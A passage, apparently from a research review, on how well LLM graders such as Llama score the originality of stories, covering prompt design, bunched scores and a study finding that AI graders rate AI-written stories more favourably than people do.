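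Llama scored each quality in a separate call, with a definition of that quality, but its originality scores were still bunched together. However, the prompt did not fully test the usual advice, because it described the scale only as running from lowest to highest and asked for the score before a short justification. More precise score descriptions might help, since Zhang, Gao and colleagues improved rankings of how engaging stories were by using human scores to rewrite the guidelines.

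*The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* reports a different pattern. People rated human-written stories as more original than AI-written ones, while AI graders gave both similar scores. The two studies conflict on whether people see a difference, but in both, the AI graders were more favourable to AI stories than people were. The AI stories in the second study didn't come from the most advanced models of the time, which may be why people found them less original.
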